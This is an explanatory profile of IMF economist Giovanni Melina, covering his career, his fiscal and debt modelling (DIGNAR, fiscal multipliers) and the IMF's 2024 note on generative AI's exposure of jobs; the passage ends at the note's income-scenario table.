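# Giovanni Melina: From Macroeconomic Modelling to IMF Research on Artificial Intelligence

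## Who is Giovanni Melina, and what posts has he held?

Giovanni Melina is an Italian macroeconomist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF, or "the Fund"), the Washington institution that lends to governments in financial difficulty and regularly reviews its member countries' economies. He is a deputy division chief in the Fund's Research Department. In most of his published work, he uses mathematical and statistical models to study government spending, public investment, debt and monetary policy, often in developing countries. He has also written about AI since January 2024, when he and seven colleagues published an IMF note on generative AI and jobs.

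Nearly all of this is joint work. The 25 journal articles in Melina's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) all have co-authors. The only works it lists that he wrote alone are three background papers for IMF country reports, two on Namibia and one on Uganda.

### Training and early posts

Melina earned his first degree, in economics and international management, at Parthenope University in Naples (2001–04), with the top mark of 110 out of 110 and honours. He stayed for a master's in international management (2005–07, same mark) and completed an MSc in economics with distinction at Birkbeck, University of London, in 2005–06. He has two doctorates, an Italian *dottorato di ricerca* in the economics of the public sector from the University of Salerno (2006–10) and a PhD in economics from Birkbeck (2007–11). Britain's Economic and Social Research Council and the Italian education ministry both supported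 him from 2007 to 2010, and Birkbeck gave him a teaching scholarship in 2009–10. In 2012 his PhD thesis won the prize for the best in Birkbeck's School of Business, Economics and Informatics.

Shorter profiles leave much of this out. The Portuguese research database CEFUP-NIPE lists only the two Naples degrees and the Birkbeck PhD, and the IMF's biographies include only the PhD.

Before finishing his studies, he worked as an economist at HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, in 2008 and as a PhD intern at the IMF in 2010. The internship probably led to a 2011 IMF working paper on public debt in the Caribbean, which he wrote with Alejandro Guerson. The paper is listed on RePEc's *Giovanni Melina* page, part of an online index of economics papers. From 2010 to 2012 he was a research fellow at the University of Surrey, where he started a long collaboration with Cristiano Cantore and Paul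 Levine on fiscal and monetary policy.

He then took his first staff post at the IMF, as an economist in the Research Department in 2012–13. He returned to academia as an assistant professor of macroeconomics at City University London, where he taught econometrics (the statistics of economic data) to undergraduates and macroeconometrics to doctoral students. City made him an associate professor in 2015. That September he went on leave to rejoin the IMF, and he kept the City title until 2017. Since 2015 he has also been a fellow of CESifo, a research network in Munich.

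### Where the records disagree

The years since 2015 are harder to put in order. In his CV Melina dates his time as an economist in the Research Department to 2015–21 and his time as a senior economist in the African Department to 2015–23, so that for six years he appears to hold both jobs. The biography on IMF's *Giovanni Melina* page, which the Fund last updated on April 21, 2025, has a simpler sequence: several years in Research, then the African Department, where he was senior desk economist on the Uganda team, then Research again. (A desk economist follows one country closely.)

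The IMF's sequence is more believable. Between 2016 and 2021, Melina contributed to IMF reports on Namibia, Thailand, Saint Lucia, Iraq, Nigeria, Guinea and Botswana. This range suggests that he was a modeller in the Research Department who helped whichever country teams asked, since an African Department economist would have little reason to work on Thailand or Iraq. His one paper on Uganda dates from 2022. An older, undated IMF biography also describes him only as an economist in the Research Department. The "2015" beside the African Department in his CV is most likely a mistake for 2021, although neither he nor the IMF has published a correction.

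According to the IMF biography, Melina was an associate professor at City "before joining the Fund", but the list of jobs lower on the same page includes his earlier internship at the Fund and job in its Research Department. The phrase is accurate only for his return in 2015. It also suggests he worked as an associate professor for longer than he did, since he can have done that job for no more than about eight months before his leave began.

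Melina's present title is also somewhat uncertain. He became deputy division chief in 2023. A 2024 speaker biography from the Joint Vienna Institute, a training centre for officials, lists him as deputy chief of the Structural and Climate Policy division, as do an IMF page from April 2025 and an undated biography on the IMF blog. His CV probably dates from shortly after April 2025, since it includes two working papers from that month but not the one that the IMF publication list dates to July 4 of that year.

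Later evidence shows his employer and division but not his rank. On December 10, 2025, he presented a paper on AI's global impact at the IMF's *Scenario Planning Workshop on the Global Economic and Financial Implications* (2025) of transformative AI, and the programme lists only "IMF" beside his name. A month later, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, a Research Department note by Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues (2026), listed him among its eight authors but gave no job titles. Florence Jaumotte, its first author, runs his division and, according to her CV, has done so since 2022, at first as acting chief. The division still had the same name on the IMF's *Florence Jaumotte* page when that page listed a blog post of May 28, 2026.

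Melina very probably still holds the post he took up in 2023, but the last firm confirmation is from 2025. *The IMF's Climate Change Work* (Citrin and Rollins, 2026), a background paper for the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, describes the merger of a climate division into a larger unit in late 2025. That division belonged to the Strategy, Policy, and Review Department, and Melina's division was not involved.

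### What the Research Department does

The IMF divides its economists between area departments, which each cover a region, and functional departments, which each cover a subject or service. The African Department is an area department. Its country teams design lending programmes and prepare Article IV consultations, the Fund's regular reviews of each member's economy. The Research Department is a functional department whose main tasks, according to the IMF research page, are to analyse economic trends, advise on policy and publish findings. Its director is also the Fund's chief economist. Silvana Tenreyro, formerly of the London School of Economics, holds the position, according to the IMF's *Silvana Tenreyro* (2026) page.

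Climate policy, which is half of the name of Melina's division, is an example of how functional and area departments split a subject. Research led the Fund's work on cutting emissions, green growth and the effects of digitalisation, and developed two global models that link the economy and the climate. Area departments then had to adapt such tools to particular countries. Citrin and Rollins found that staff in area departments felt the functional departments cared too much about research and policy papers and too little about operational help, and that some thought the models too general for small or vulnerable economies. Staff in functional departments responded that checking the area departments' papers before publication took a great deal of their time.

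Melina has worked on both sides of this divide. His country papers, which cover places as small as Saint Lucia, are the kind of adaptation the area departments wanted more of.

### Working papers, discussion notes and the World Economic Outlook

Melina has published in most of the IMF's series, which differ in how much institutional weight they carry. A publication with the IMF logo on its cover does not necessarily represent the IMF's position.

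A working paper is research in progress that its authors circulate for comments, often years before a journal publishes the final version. The views in it are theirs alone. One of Melina's papers, on whether governments should invest in roads or schools, came out as an IMF working paper in 2017 and in the journal *Macroeconomic Dynamics* in 2021.

A Staff Discussion Note is aimed more directly at policy. It usually combines several pieces of analysis on one question, opens with an executive summary, and ends with recommendations to governments. A senior official authorises its release; for the 2026 skills note this was Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the head of Research. Even so, according to the notice on the cover of Jaumotte and colleagues' note, the views are those of the authors and not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board or its management, and the series is meant to invite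 comments and debate. A newspaper that reports "the IMF says" on the basis of such a note is therefore attributing the argument of a few economists to the whole institution. Melina's best-known AI paper, the January 2024 note on jobs, belongs to this series.

The *World Economic Outlook*, the staff's survey of the world economy, ranks higher. The Fund publishes it every spring and autumn, with forecasts and a few chapters on special topics. The Executive Directors, who represent the member governments, discuss it before publication, and the staff can take account of their comments. They met on September 28, 2026 to discuss the October edition. The report expresses the view of the IMF staff as a body, but not necessarily that of the Directors or their governments, according to the disclaimer in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Melina co-wrote a chapter on structural reforms in the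 October 2019 edition.

Sometimes the same research appears under two of these labels. "Power Hungry: How AI Will Drive Energy Demand" appeared in April 2025 both as a special feature in the *World Economic Outlook*, which presents the staff's view, and as a working paper, which presents the views of Melina and his five colleagues.

### The tools: models, calibration and vector autoregressions

Melina's CV lists "DSGE models" among his research interests, and two of his early journal articles have "SVAR" in their titles. DSGE models and SVARs are two quite different ways of studying how a policy affects an economy.

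A general equilibrium model is a mathematical model of a whole economy in which households, firms and the government respond to one another. The usual modern kind is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. "Dynamic" means that it runs over time, and "stochastic" means that it includes unexpected shocks. Suppose a government borrows to build a road. Builders hire workers, which pushes up wages, so other firms have to pay more for labour. Once the road opens, deliveries become cheaper and those firms produce more. Meanwhile, households expect higher taxes when the debt falls due, so they save part of their extra income. A study of the construction industry alone would capture only the first of these effects. A general equilibrium model solves for all of them together by finding the wages, prices and interest rates at which everyone's plans are compatible.

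The equations do not come with numbers attached. Calibration means choosing those numbers from data or earlier studies, so that the model resembles a particular economy. A standard example is patience. Many models include a discount factor, β, which measures how much a household values satisfaction next year compared with satisfaction today. In a simple model without growth, when the economy has settled down, β and the inflation-adjusted interest rate r must satisfy

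β × (1 + r) = 1.

If the interest rate in the data is 4 percent, the modeller sets β to 1/1.04, or about 0.96. At a rate of 2 percent, β would be about 0.98, and households would be more patient and more willing to save. A full model needs dozens of such choices. Some are based on good data and others on little more than convention, which matters most in poor countries, where data are scarce. Two teams can use the same equations to study the same question and get different answers because they calibrated them differently, so a careful team varies the uncertain numbers and reports whether its conclusion still holds.

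A vector autoregression, or VAR, begins from the data instead. It is a statistical model in which the past values of several economic series together explain each one of them. Take two series, the quarterly growth of output (y) and of government spending (g), and suppose that past data produced these invented estimates:

y this quarter = 0.5 × y last quarter + 0.2 × g last quarter + surprise

g this quarter = 0.6 × g last quarter − 0.1 × y last quarter + surprise

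If spending growth unexpectedly rises by one percentage point, output growth does not change in that quarter. It is 0.2 points higher in the next quarter and 0.22 points higher in the one after, and then the effect fades. Economists call this path an impulse response.

Surprise changes in spending are hard to identify. Spending and output often jump in the same quarter, and the equations alone cannot show whether the spending raised output or a change in the economy moved the spending. To separate the two, the economist has to add an assumption, for instance that a government needs more than three months to react to news about growth. A VAR with such assumptions is called a structural VAR, or SVAR, and its results are only as reliable as the assumptions. Melina worked on this problem with Matteo Fragetta in articles of 2011 and 2013, one on fiscal shocks and the other on monetary policy,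 in which they used the data to help choose their assumptions.

A VAR requires little theory about how people behave, but it can only describe responses like those in its sample, and it is of little use to a country with ten years of patchy data or a government considering an untried policy. A DSGE model can simulate a policy without precedent, but its results depend on its equations and calibration. IMF economists use both. In the October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, IMF staff used a four-variable VAR in a feature on energy prices and model simulations in the chapters on cost-of-living crises and corporate taxes.

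## What did his research on fiscal policy, public investment and debt find?

A good part of Melina's research before 2024 concerns whether a poor country that discovers gas can borrow against the future revenue to build the roads and power stations it needs now, without losing control of its debt. The revenue may take perhaps ten years to start arriving. Melina and several sets of co-authors find that a government can do this if it raises investment gradually and spends the money well, but that rushing brings little extra growth and a serious risk. Another large part of his research measures how much output changes when governments spend more or cut back.

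### How the DIGNAR model works

*Debt sustainability, public investment, and natural resources in developing countries* (Melina, Yang and Zanna, 2016) presents a general equilibrium model of borrowing and public investment in resource-rich developing countries. The model is called DIGNAR, for Debt, Investment, Growth and Natural Resources, and first circulated in a 2014 IMF working paper, when Melina was teaching at City. It combines two earlier IMF models. In the Debt, Investment and Growth (DIG) model, which Edward Buffie and colleagues published in 2012, governments can borrow to invest, but there is no oil or gas sector. A model by Andrew Berg and colleagues has a resource sector but no borrowing. IMF country teams needed both features. The framework that the IMF and World Bank used to judge poor countries' debts was also of limited help, because it did not explicitly link investment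 to growth.

A simulation begins with resource revenue. The user enters a forecast of production and prices, and the government collects a fixed share as a royalty. Governments have some influence over how fast companies extract resources, but the authors leave this out. They argue that production in low-income countries mostly depends on deals with foreign multinationals, so modelling this influence would add little.

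The royalties go into the budget along with taxes, aid and user fees. The government saves any surplus in a resource fund abroad, which earns 2.7 percent a year after inflation (the average return of Norway's oil fund from 1997 to 2011). It covers any shortfall from the fund until the balance reaches a floor, which is zero in the main simulations.

The user also chooses how public investment changes over time. Under "spend-as-you-go", the government invests each year's windfall immediately. Under a "delinked" plan, investment rises smoothly to a target, regardless of that year's gas market conditions.

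Not all of this spending turns into useful capital. Gurara, Melina and Zanna (2019), in *Some Policy Lessons from Country Applications of the DIG and DIGNAR Models*, give the basic equation:

k(t) = (1 − δ) × k(t−1) + ε × i(t)

Here k is the stock of public capital, δ is the share that wears out each year, i is investment spending, and ε is public investment efficiency, a number between 0 and 1. Corruption, cost overruns and badly chosen projects lower ε.

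The table gives an example with invented countries. Each has long invested 7 a year and now spends 10 for one year. As in DIGNAR, 7 percent of the capital wears out annually, and a 1 percent rise in public capital adds about 0.15 percent to output.

| | Efficiency stays at 0.8 | Efficiency stays at 0.4 | Efficiency rises from 0.4 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital at the start | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Left after wear | 74.4 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
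| Added by spending 10 | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| Capital at the end | 82.4 | 41.2 | 42.2 |
| Growth of capital | 3.0% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Gain in output | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

With efficiency at 0.8, the country builds twice as much capital for the same money as it would at 0.4. But output rises by the same amount, because a less efficient country starts with so little capital that each new road adds more to output. Gurara and colleagues take this result from Berg and others, and it depends on the type of production function in these models. An *improvement* in efficiency does raise growth. In the example, moving from 0.4 to 0.5 nearly doubles the gain.

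DIGNAR adds two complications. Capital wears out faster if the government neglects maintenance, and efficiency drops if investment rises too fast, because a country has only so many engineers and competent officials. Economists call this second problem limited absorptive capacity. In the main calibration, efficiency is 0.5 until investment is 75 percent above its initial level. For spending beyond that threshold it is

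0.5 × e^(−25 × overshoot),

where the overshoot is measured as a share of initial investment. With an overshoot of 10 percentage points, only about 4 cents of each extra dollar become capital. The limit is therefore close to a cliff. The authors cite research showing that such bottlenecks exist, but they give no estimate to support the figure of 25. They chose it so that average efficiency would fall to about half if investment spiked to around 200 percent above its starting level.

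In the model, growth comes from public capital making private firms more productive, and the amount of growth depends on the assumed return on that capital. In the calibration, public investment of 6 percent of GDP at an efficiency of 0.5 sustains a public capital stock of about 43 percent of GDP. Dividing the output elasticity of public capital, 0.15, by 0.43 gives a gross return of 35 percent, or 28 percent after depreciation. Melina and his coauthors place this at the high end of the range in earlier work.

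Spending the windfall at home also pushes up local prices and the real exchange rate, which hurts exporters outside the gas sector. Economists call this Dutch disease. In DIGNAR, the damage can last because firms learn less when they cut production.

Once the fund is empty, the government has to borrow. Official lenders charge zero interest after inflation, but they decide how much to lend. Commercial loans from abroad cost 6 percent and domestic debt costs 10 percent. Domestic borrowing also takes savings that private firms would have used.

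Taxes or spending must eventually adjust to stop the debt from growing. The main simulations use the consumption tax, which begins at 10 percent and each year moves halfway towards the rate that would close the budget gap. If that rate were 14 percent, the tax would rise to 12 percent in the first year and 13 percent in the second. In the simulations of borrowing, Gurara and colleagues cap the tax at 12.5 percent because poor countries struggle to collect more. If the cap holds the tax down for too long, interest payments outpace revenue and the debt explodes.

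### What the simulations showed

The first experiment compares spend-as-you-go with the delinked plan, without extra borrowing, in an average low-income country that has just found gas. Under spend-as-you-go, investment fluctuates with gas revenue, and when it peaks, its average efficiency falls from 50 percent to almost 25 percent. The delinked plan keeps investment steady and builds a fund of around 150 percent of GDP if gas revenue arrives as expected, or 25 percent if production and prices collapse from 2025.

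Even so, saving is not always better. Melina and colleagues measure the difference in welfare as a permanent change in consumption. If all goes well, the delinked plan leaves households worse off by a fairly small 0.27 percent, because the government keeps money in the fund that it could have invested at a high return. If revenue collapses, the fund acts as insurance and households are 0.57 percent better off.

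In the second experiment, the government can borrow abroad, and investment reaches the same long-run level by a slow, gradual or aggressive path. Moving from the slow path to the gradual one is worth more than 1 percent of consumption in both revenue scenarios. Moving on to the aggressive path brings a further gain of 0.01 percent in the good scenario but a loss of 0.05 percent in the bad one, in which debt appears to explode.

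A loss of 0.05 percent seems very small for a debt explosion, probably because of the calibration. Lenders charge the same 6 percent however much the government owes, and the model doesn't include default. The welfare figures therefore leave out most of the harm of a debt crisis. The paper is also inconsistent about this case, because a later comparison of foreign and domestic loans describes debt on the same aggressive path as stable if the money comes from abroad.

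Melina and his co-authors acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the calibration. When they let efficiency rise from 0.5 to 0.7 over time, the exploding debt becomes sustainable with the same investment plan and gas revenue. If public capital is also somewhat more productive, the extra growth doubles in the long run. Besides the usual checks on calibration, they recommend simulating many revenue paths, as other IMF economists did for Angola, and write that judgment "is still critical". A forecast of sustainable debt may therefore depend almost entirely on the assumption that project management will improve.

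### Natural gas in Mozambique

In an early application of the model, *Natural Gas, Public Investment and Debt Sustainability in Mozambique*, Melina and Xiong (2013) asked how much the government should invest before gas exports began. Oil companies had found about 200 trillion cubic feet of gas off northern Mozambique and planned to start exporting it in liquefied form around 2020. At its peak, the gas would bring the government 9 percent of non-oil GDP a year, or roughly a third of its revenue.

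They set efficiency at 60 percent, partly because leading international companies were due to build most of the projects, and the return on public capital at 15 percent. They then compared three plans:

- **Conservative:** investment stays flat until gas production begins. Debt does not rise, and government savings eventually reach up to 60 percent of GDP, but the country waits almost a decade for the extra growth.
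- **Gradual:** investment rises slowly ahead of production. Debt peaks at 50 percent of GDP in 2019–20 and then declines.
- **Aggressive:** investment surges early. Debt peaks at 70 percent of GDP, and private consumption falls further as taxes rise to service it.

The aggressive plan adds more debt than the gradual one but produces about as much public capital, and growth outside the gas sector is higher for only two years. Melina and Xiong also tested a bad scenario with 20 percent less gas, lower prices and earlier exhaustion of the reserves. In that scenario, debt explodes under the aggressive plan but stays manageable under the gradual one, and they recommend the gradual plan. Gurara and colleagues later described the scenario as 80 percent less gas, but in the original paper output falls *to* 80 percent of the baseline.

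The case against borrowing heavily on uncertain revenue is strong and doesn't depend much on the details of the model. The claim that faster investment would build hardly any more capital is weaker. Melina and Xiong assumed that efficiency starts to fall once investment is 50 percent above its 2012 level, which is also their long-run target. This assumption almost guarantees that a plan that overshoots the target will be less efficient. They defend the threshold as close to estimates for sub-Saharan Africa by the economist Lant Pritchett, but, as in the main DIGNAR paper, they simply chose how steeply efficiency falls beyond it.

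Better management could matter more than timing. In another simulation, efficiency rises from 60 to almost 70 percent over 18 years and better project selection lifts the return from 15 to 20 percent. As a result, growth outside the gas sector is more than half a percentage point higher each year for over 15 years. Melina and Xiong present this as one possible example, because Mozambique had no record of investing gas money on which to base a realistic estimate.

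### Lessons from 65 applications, and a toolkit

By 2019 IMF staff had applied DIG or DIGNAR more than 65 times. Gurara and colleagues reviewed these studies and drew five lessons.

| Lesson | Example from the simulations |
|---|---|
| Improve efficiency and choose better projects | Botswana: raising efficiency from 60 to 80 percent and returns from 15 to 20 percent adds 1.2 percentage points to annual growth outside mining |
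| Raise investment gradually | Kazakhstan: investing 12 percent of GDP instead of 6.4 percent adds just over 0.2 points to annual non-oil growth, but consumption falls by up to 5 percent |
| Collect more tax at home | Central African monetary union: a higher value-added tax lowers debt, and non-oil output dips before it recovers |
| Use aid where possible | Serbia: with grants and cheap loans, consumption taxes are about 1 point lower and growth 0.2 points higher than with ordinary borrowing |
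| Save some resource revenue abroad | Mozambique: by the fourth year, the real exchange rate rises twice as much under the aggressive plan as under the gradual one |

Few finance ministers would find any of this surprising. Gurara and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the models quantify effects that people previously discussed only in general terms. This is a fair answer, but the 65 studies are not independent tests, because they share most of their equations. If those equations exaggerate the drawbacks of moving fast, every application will have the same error.

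The models may be more convincing as a check on other forecasts. When IMF economists ran official projections for Togo through DIG, they found that the forecasters had implicitly assumed a long decline in exports relative to GDP. Part of that decline amounted to an unintended assumption that exporters would become less productive, and the team corrected the projections.

Running DIGNAR originally required some skill in Matlab, a programming language, and Dynare, a program for solving such models. During the Covid-19 pandemic the IMF extended the model and added an Excel interface. *DIGNAR-19 Toolkit Manual* (Aligishiev, Melina and Zanna, 2021) is a guide for economists with little or no experience of the underlying software. The IMF recommends the toolkit to officials in finance ministries, debt agencies and central banks on its *DIGNAR-19 Toolkit* page. The toolkit includes tools for simulations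 and graphs and a "realism tool", according to a webinar summary from CCAMTAC, the IMF's training centre for the Caucasus, Central Asia and Mongolia. Melina and Zamid Aligishiev used the new version in 2021 to estimate economic risks in Botswana. A similar toolkit for countries prone to natural disasters followed, and *User Manual for the DIGNAD Toolkit* (Aligishiev, Ruane and Sultanov, 2023) explains how to use it.

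### Fiscal multipliers

In richer countries, the usual question about public spending is what it does to output over the next few years. The fiscal multiplier measures this:

multiplier = change in output ÷ change in government spending

If a government spends an extra €1 billion and output rises by €1.5 billion, the multiplier is 1.5. It exceeds 1 when people who earn the money spend it again, creating income for others. It falls below 1 when government spending displaces private spending, for instance through higher interest rates or taxes. Cuts work the same way, so with a multiplier of 1.5, €1 billion of austerity lowers output by €1.5 billion.

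Waste also lowers the multiplier. Gurara and colleagues report an application of the DIGNAR model to the Central African monetary union in which each dollar of public investment eventually adds 64 cents to non-oil output if absorptive capacity is unlimited, but only 41 cents if it is limited.

After the financial crisis of 2008, several European governments began cutting their deficits while their economies were still weak. *Successful Austerity in the United States, Europe and Japan* (Batini, Callegari and Melina, 2012) used regime-switching vector autoregressions (VARs) to study the likely damage from such cuts. An ordinary VAR has one set of coefficients for all periods, so a spending cut has the same estimated effect in a boom as in a slump. A regime-switching VAR has separate coefficients for each, so the multiplier (the change in output per unit of fiscal change) can differ between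 them. The paper also estimated how likely cuts of different sizes and types were to cause a recession.

Batini and colleagues concluded that governments should cut smoothly and gradually, especially if the economy is in recession and lenders already demand a high premium on public debt. They reason that in these cases austerity succeeds only if it preserves growth. An invented example shows why timing can matter. Suppose the multiplier is 1.5 in a recession and 0.5 in a boom. A government that cuts spending by 3 percent of GDP during the recession loses 4.5 percent of output. If it cuts 1 percent during the recession and 2 percent after the economy recovers, it loses 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5 percent.

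This fits the results from DIGNAR, where gradual investment also does better than a rapid increase. The agreement carries some weight because the methods are so different. The VARs do not rely on an assumed return on roads or a chosen efficiency penalty, but they need data from enough past recessions, and recessions are rare. A government that can no longer sell its debt to investors may also have no time to act gradually.

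The multiplier may also depend on the central bank. Normally, when extra government spending pushes up inflation, the central bank raises interest rates, which discourages private spending and offsets part of the stimulus. At the effective lower bound, where rates are so low that the bank can hardly cut them further, it may leave them there while the economy picks up. In standard theory, the stimulus should then have a larger effect. Melina, Adalgiso Amendola, Mario Di Serio and Matteo Fragetta examined this question using euro-area data in "The Euro-Area Government Spending Multiplier at the Effective Lower Bound" (*European Economic Review*, 2020). In later papers, he and various co-authors examined whether the multiplier depends on the gap between interest rates and growth (2021), on whether the money goes to green projects (2022), and on whether weak demand or a supply problem caused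 the recession (2024).

### Labour and human capital

DIG and DIGNAR are of little use for studying jobs because wages in the models adjust until everyone who wants to work at the going rate can do so, which rules out unemployment. Gurara and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 2019 and mentioned a project to fill it.

Two of Melina's other papers deal with labour. "A Fiscal Stimulus and Jobless Recovery", a 2014 article with Cristiano Cantore and Paul Levine in the *Scandinavian Journal of Economics*, is about government spending and recoveries in which output picks up but employment does not. In "Sectoral Labor Mobility and Optimal Monetary Policy", published in *Macroeconomic Dynamics* in 2023, he and Alessandro Cantelmo connect interest-rate policy with how easily workers move between industries.

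His main paper on human capital, the skills and knowledge that make workers productive, is "Investing in Public Infrastructure: Roads or Schools?" (2021). Melina, Manoj Atolia, Bin Grace Li and Ricardo Marto wanted to explain why poor countries build roads but neglect schools, even though educated workers are scarce. They extended the DIG model so that households can give up work and leisure to study, and the government pays to build and run schools.

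Roads and schools cost similar amounts to build, but schools cost more to run. A road also helps firms fairly soon, whereas a school pays off only after its pupils have grown up and found work. Gurara and colleagues found that, largely because of this delay, a government that cared only about its citizens' welfare would put no more than about half of a large investment programme into schools, even when they assumed a return 15 percent higher for schools than for roads.

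Politicians who want to be re-elected have shorter horizons. The team modelled this by ignoring all benefits after a certain date, and found that a government with a horizon of less than 30 years would build no schools. A very large investment programme could weaken the bias against schools by making growth come sooner, but it would increase the risks to public debt. Aid that donors reserve for education was the most robust remedy in the simulations. The 30-year figure depends on the assumed returns and on how long pupils take to become productive, so it is not an estimate for any particular country.

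## What did the IMF's 2024 note on generative AI and jobs find, and what was his part in it?

Almost 40 percent of the world's workers are in occupations that overlap heavily with what AI can do, and in advanced economies the share is about 60 percent. These are the best-known findings of *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), the Staff Discussion Note that Melina and seven colleagues published in January 2024. *Gen-AI* also examines how easily workers change jobs, what AI might do to incomes, and how ready countries are to adopt it. Melina's only individual credit in the note is for a one-page box on how AI could help developing countries, but he presented the whole note at least three times that year.

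### Melina's part

In 2023, the year Melina became a deputy division chief, some of his colleagues in the Research Department were already working on AI and jobs. That October, *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) proposed the measure the note relies on. Pizzinelli, Panton and their three co-authors thanked Melina for his comments, then wrote the note with him, Florence Jaumotte and Emma Rockall.

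The eight names are listed alphabetically, so their order doesn't show who did what. The note credits a box on the exposure measure to Carlo Pizzinelli and the box on developing countries to Melina, but does not credit the rest to individuals. It draws on background papers about exposure, job moves and the economic model, none of which lists Melina as an author. As deputy head of the Structural and Climate Policy division, he may well have helped to plan or edit the note, but no document records this. Five of the eight later wrote a follow-up without him, *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025).

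In his box, Melina argues that AI could reduce inequality in developing countries as well as increase it. It could help governments detect fraud, farmers predict pests, and clinics with too few doctors diagnose patients. It could also help lenders use unconventional data to assess people with no credit history. Much of his evidence comes from older digital technology, such as the systems Namibia, Peru, Zambia and Uganda used to pay out aid quickly during Covid-19 lockdowns. This evidence makes his argument plausible, but it is not about AI itself. He also warns about biased and opaque systems and says success would take substantial investment and political commitment.

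His first recorded talk on the note was at the Joint Vienna Institute's March 25, 2024 webinar, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On May 9, he and his co-author Marina Tavares presented at the Center for Global Development's event *How Will AI Transform Work and Jobs in Developing Countries?* (2024). He also spoke at Brookings' October 22 seminar, *Digital Transformation and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Jaumotte also presented the note, in her March 14 talk *Gen-AI* (Jaumotte, 2024).

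*AI, Work, Macroeconomic Impacts, and Distribution*, Melina's slides for the Brookings seminar, follows the note closely. But he concludes more bluntly that AI "may lead to a large increase in inequality", whereas wage inequality falls in one of the note's three scenarios.

### How the note scores occupations

The note starts from an index that the researchers Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published in 2021. They took ten uses of AI, such as translation and image recognition, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension. A crowd-sourced survey rated how closely each use relates to each ability. Oral comprehension, for instance, scores 0.89 with translation and 0.37 with image recognition. Adding up the ten ratings gives each ability a total, A. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted average:

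exposure = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I)

Here L is how common the ability is in the occupation and I is how important it is. Both come from O*NET, a US government database of occupations. In an invented example, oral comprehension has a total of 4 and physical strength has a total of 1. If their weights, L × I, are 12 and 4, the occupation's exposure is (48 + 4) ÷ 16 = 3.25. With the weights reversed, it is 1.75.

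The index shows where people could use AI, but not whether it would replace the worker or help. Pizzinelli and colleagues therefore added a measure of complementarity, θ, built from six components:

- face-to-face communication and public speaking
- responsibility for results and for other people's health
- outdoor work and physical closeness to others
- the gravity of errors, and how freely and often the worker makes decisions
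- how far the work resists routine and automation
- the education and training that the job requires

They reasoned that societies will want a human in charge where mistakes are serious, and that long training leaves room to teach people how to use AI. The average of the six, on a scale from 0 to 1, runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral surgeons. The adjusted exposure is:

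adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

where θ_min is the lowest value, 0.31. Suppose a judge and a telemarketer both have an exposure of 0.9, and that θ is 0.75 for the judge and 0.45 for the telemarketer. (These values are invented.) The judge's adjusted score is 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.50 and the telemarketer's is 0.9 × 0.86 = 0.77. An annex to the 2024 note misprints this formula with a bracket missing, which would cut even the hand cutters' score by more than 60 percent when it should leave it unchanged.

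The note uses a simpler method for its headline figures. An occupation counts as highly exposed if its unadjusted exposure score is above the median for all occupations, and as highly complementary if its complementarity score is above the median. Judges are high on both, because AI handles text well but few people would accept a verdict from an unsupervised machine. Telemarketers are about as exposed as lawyers but have low complementarity, because AI could easily take over much of their work.

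Some classifications are less settled. The note lists surgeons as highly exposed, but Pizzinelli and colleagues had put them in the low-exposure group three months earlier.

### Which workers are exposed

Cazzaniga and colleagues applied these categories to employment data from the International Labour Organization. The table shows the average result per 100 jobs in each group of countries.

| | Highly exposed | of which high complementarity | of which low complementarity | Less exposed |
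|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 60 | 27 | 33 | 40 |
| Emerging markets | 40 | 16 | 24 | 60 |
| Low-income countries | 26 | 8 | 18 | 74 |

According to the note's summary, "about half" of the exposed jobs in advanced economies may suffer from AI. That means 33 out of every 100 jobs, in which AI could replace important tasks and might lower pay or hiring, though the note does not predict that these jobs will disappear. In another 27, AI is more likely to make workers more productive, provided they learn to use it.

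Poor countries have fewer exposed jobs because more people there work on farms or in other manual jobs. But their exposed jobs look more vulnerable. In low-income countries, 69 percent of exposed jobs have low complementarity (18 of 26 percentage points), compared with 55 percent in advanced economies.

Within countries, women are usually more exposed than men. In the United States, 68 percent of women and 51 percent of men work in highly exposed occupations, according to Pizzinelli and colleagues. India is an exception because so many women there work in agriculture. In most of the six countries in the study, around 90 percent of college graduates are highly exposed, but many have professional jobs with high complementarity. The risky jobs are spread fairly evenly across income levels, whereas earlier automation mainly threatened middle-income workers. The jobs likely to benefit are concentrated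 among high earners.

### Moving from one job to another

Workers in jobs vulnerable to AI could reduce their risk by changing occupation. To see how often people had made such moves, the team used surveys that follow workers in the UK and Brazil for five quarters, and sorted their old and new jobs by exposure to AI.

Among college graduates, 29.8 percent in the UK and 43.7 percent in Brazil changed occupation in a year, and the rates for other workers were only slightly lower. More than a third of the graduates who left low-complementarity jobs moved to high-complementarity ones, which usually pay better, but workers without degrees made this move less often. Older workers who lost a job were less likely than younger ones to have another a year later.

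Many graduates began in low-complementarity jobs and moved up in their twenties and thirties. The authors point out that if AI reduces the number of clerical jobs, it could remove this first step, though it might also help beginners gain experience faster. The survey data cannot show how AI will affect these moves, because they were collected when it had barely changed the labour market. In 2022, a graduate looking for a better job did not have to compete with large numbers of displaced clerks.

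### Incomes, inequality and output

To estimate the effects on the whole economy, the team used a model calibrated to the UK, in which people differ in skills and wealth. In the model, AI affects incomes because it takes over tasks that people used to do, shifts demand towards jobs that it complements, and can raise productivity. The team assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential and that labour's share of national income falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in the UK between 1980 and 2014. They compared three scenarios.

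| Scenario | Output | Total income | Wage inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low complementarity | up almost 10% | rises at the top, thanks to capital income | falls |
| High complementarity | up about as much | down 2% for low earners, up almost 8% at the top | rises |
| High complementarity and high productivity | up 16% | up 2% for low earners, up almost 14% at the top | rises |

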